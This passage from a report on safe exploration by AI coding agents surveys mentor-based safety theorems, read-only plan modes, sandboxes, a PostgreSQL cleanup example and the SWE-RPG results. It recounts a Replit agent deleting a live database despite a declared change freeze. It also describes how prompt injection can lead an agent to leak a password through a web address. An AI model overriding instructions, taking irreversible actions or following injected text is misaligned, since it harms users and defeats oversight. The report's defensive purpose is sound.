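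The other condition is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough that the agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. For some classes, this is enough even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. For others, the situations must also be random enough not to cluster too tightly.

The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but before taking an action it compares the current situation with earlier ones in which the mentor chose that action. If none is close enough, it asks for help. The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the comparison limits the risk of each. For longer runs the agent requires a closer match, and the total extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero. Because safety is measured relative to the mentor, the agent will be careless if the mentor is.

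The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with irreversible changes, infinitely many possible states and no resets, but the agent must ask a very large number of questions. If each situation has *n* features, the number of questions grows roughly like *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) over *T* steps. Ignoring constants, an agent taking a million steps would ask on about 3 per cent of them with one feature and 53 per cent with ten. The proof also assumes the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which is still an open problem. Overconfident language models, like those in the section on checking, would often fail to ask.

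In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use two triggers to decide when the mentor takes over. The agent normally maximises expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward as low as −*L* is possible, so once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. If it gives probability *p* to receiving −*L* from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*. The mentor takes over when the expected value falls to −1. If *L* is 999, this happens once *p* reaches 0.2 per cent. The mentor also takes over at random, less often but for longer as time goes on, so that the agent can learn better strategies.

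The researchers prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor. If *L* is large enough, it is also never the first to cause a catastrophe that a short computer program could recognise. Each extra bit in that program doubles the *L* required. Matching the mentor can take a long time. Under the schedule in the proof, with a discount of 0.99, the mentor would still take over at random for about 70 per cent of the actions around step one million and 26 per cent around step one billion. No computer can run the agent exactly, and its caution also blocks harmless new actions. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint.

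When no mentor is available, an agent may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain for a reward of zero. Following the policy can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works in familiar situations, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. If the agent sometimes meets extremely unfamiliar situations, always acting in the first round can make its expected loss infinite. The paper's cautious algorithm acts only when a situation is familiar enough and the evidence so far doesn't show that acting would be harmful. For any fixed mix of situations, its average regret falls to zero in the long run. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to start learning and should always abstain.

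An agent working on a database can usually abstain safely by leaving it alone, but a self-driving car on a motorway has no such option because stopping suddenly is also dangerous.

### Explore mode as a set of permissions

These theorems rely on the agent to recognise when it is in danger. Developers of coding agents also use a simpler protection. They remove the agent's ability to make changes while it explores. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, this read-only mode deliberately makes some events temporarily inaccessible. Even if the agent chooses its probes badly, it can't delete anything.

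An explore mode consists of a policy for choosing probes and permissions that determine what those probes can do. A prompt that tells the agent to gather information without changing anything affects only the policy.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode for Claude Code, in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan. Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. If the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks in a session, the agent still has instructions not to edit, but the software doesn't enforce them.

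Other products draw the boundary in different places:

| Product | What the agent can do while exploring | Limits and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's plan mode | Read files and run exploratory commands | A second model or the user reviews commands outside a built-in read-only set |
| Codex's read-only mode | Inspect files | It can't edit them |
| Snowflake's plan mode | Run database queries that only read, and ask questions | It can't edit files or run commands that change the system |
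| Continue's plan mode | Read and search files, and use any connected outside tool | It can't use the terminal, but an outside tool might make changes |

The last row shows why a "read-only" label can mislead. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* lists all tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to other software, as available. If one of those tools can update customer records, so can the agent. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* is closer to what the database task needs because it names the kinds of query the agent may run. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before using an outside tool labelled as destructive. That protection depends on the developer labelling the tool correctly.

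Some products use a separate agent for searching. Claude Code, for example, has a built-in subagent called Explore, which searches a project with read-only tools, so it can't write or edit files.

A *sandbox* limits what a running command can reach. When OpenAI's Codex runs on a developer's computer, the operating system enforces these limits. By default, Codex has no network access and can write only inside the project's folder. This kind of sandbox protects the rest of the computer from a mistaken command, but not the files in that folder.

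### One task from reading to deleting

The developer's request to "clean up the old database" shows how the permissions can change as the agent learns more. Suppose the server runs PostgreSQL, a widely used database program.

The agent starts by checking the databases through a read-only account, because some commands that seem only to inspect data can change it. In PostgreSQL, EXPLAIN shows how the database would run a command, but EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs it, so an agent that uses it to inspect a DELETE command deletes the rows. The read-only account would block this, while a filter that checks only the first word might not. The account should also have a time limit for each query, because a very large one can slow the live website without changing any data.

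The agent then asks whether the developer wants the data deleted or archived. It writes a plan that gives the database's exact name, the evidence that nobody uses it, the time of each check and the backup that could restore it.

The agent can then do a *dry run*, which shows what a command would do without making the change. The safest way here is to restore the backup on a test server and run the deletion there, which also shows whether the backup works. PostgreSQL lets the agent delete a table and then cancel the deletion, but anyone else who needs the table has to wait until the agent cancels, so the agent should do this on the test server too.

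If the developer approves, the agent should receive temporary permission to change only that database. Approval in Claude Code can be broader because it moves the session into another permission mode, where the user chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent continue with fewer interruptions. After the developer approves a plan to delete one database, the agent could then make other changes that the developer never considered.

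With its new permission, the agent first renames the database. PostgreSQL rejects this command if anyone else is connected, so renaming is also a last check for open connections. If a program fails over the next week because it can't find the database, the agent can restore the name, return to read-only access and investigate. If nothing fails, the agent can delete the database.

### Finding where to edit but not what to protect

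A read-only phase helps only if the agent finds out what it needs to know. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 163 programming tasks from 31 projects. For each task, they used the original developers' work to list the requirements that the request left unstated and the parts of a good plan. In one task, a program wrongly removed spaces when importing one type of file. The repair had to leave another type of file alone, but the request didn't say so.

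The researchers ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six language models each. Another model scored how much of the reference plan each run covered. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Agent | Where to edit | How to make the change | Constraints and validation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
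| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% | 33.0% |

All three agents were best at covering where to make a change, and worst at covering its constraints and how to test it. An agent that might do harm especially needs to know the constraints, because they include what it must leave unchanged. Zhou and colleagues call this information "pre-code", but the judge assessed each whole run. Constraints found after editing began still counted, so coverage before the first edit may have been lower.

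OpenCode covered the least of the reference plans but solved slightly more tasks than the others. Perhaps it wrote down less of what it had worked out, or many details in those plans weren't necessary.

The researchers also attributed failures in 46.7 per cent of all runs to misunderstood requirements or poor planning. This may overstate the importance of early mistakes, because the judge assigned each failed run to the earliest stage at which it went wrong. The agents worked alone, so they couldn't ask anyone about unstated requirements. The study also didn't compare runs with and without a read-only phase, so it shows what an agent should look for in such a phase but not how much the phase would help.

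### Would a read-only phase have prevented real damage?

The car-rental software company described at the start of this report lost its database and backups in nine seconds, too quickly for a person to step in. An enforced read-only phase would have blocked the deletion, but only while the phase lasted. The agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and if the user had approved a reasonable plan, it could have made the same guess with full permissions. It would have been better to require separate approval for every deletion and to keep backups that the agent's account couldn't delete.

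Read-only permissions would have made a clear difference in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor trying out the product. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the database. Afterwards, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and was working on a planning-only mode.

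Claude Code's auto mode now offers some protection against both kinds of mistake. A second model reviews actions before they run. By default, it blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, and the deletion of databases and similar resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. The rule is also hard to apply to vague requests, because it can be unclear whether "the old database" names a particular one.

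### What safe exploration costs

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users can't start a large task and walk away if Claude must ask for approval before every file change and command. Some developers respond by turning the checks off, so asking too often can leave an agent with no protection. Auto mode reduces interruptions, but it also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, which saves time on routine work but adds risk when the request is ambiguous.

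Reading also uses tokens, which cost money. Developers can run the Explore subagent on a cheaper model. To keep searches fast and inexpensive, Anthropic has it skip the project's standing instructions. If those instructions contain the only warning that a certain database is still in use, the subagent won't see it unless the main agent passes it on.

An agent that reads widely is also more likely to come across malicious text. A web page or a comment in a file can contain instructions written to look as if they came from the user, an attack called *prompt injection*. Read-only access to files doesn't prevent all the harm. If the agent can read passwords and open web pages, an attacker can get it to send out a password as part of a web address. The agent might also copy a malicious step into its plan and carry it out after the user approves. Network limits help prevent leaks. For its own use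 of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and has the agent fetch stored copies of web pages. The risk of a malicious step is a reason for the user to read the plan closely and for the agent to note where each step came from.

Findings can also go out of date while the agent waits for approval. In the earlier database example, the agent had to be about 99 per cent sure before deletion was worthwhile. Suppose its checks leave no doubt that the database is unused, but each hour there is a 0.5 per cent chance that some program starts using it. After about two hours, the agent is no longer sure enough. If the developer takes hours to approve the plan, the agent should repeat the checks that could change the decision just before it acts. It doesn't have to repeat the whole exploring phase, because the size of the database and the developer's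 reason for deleting it are unlikely to have changed.
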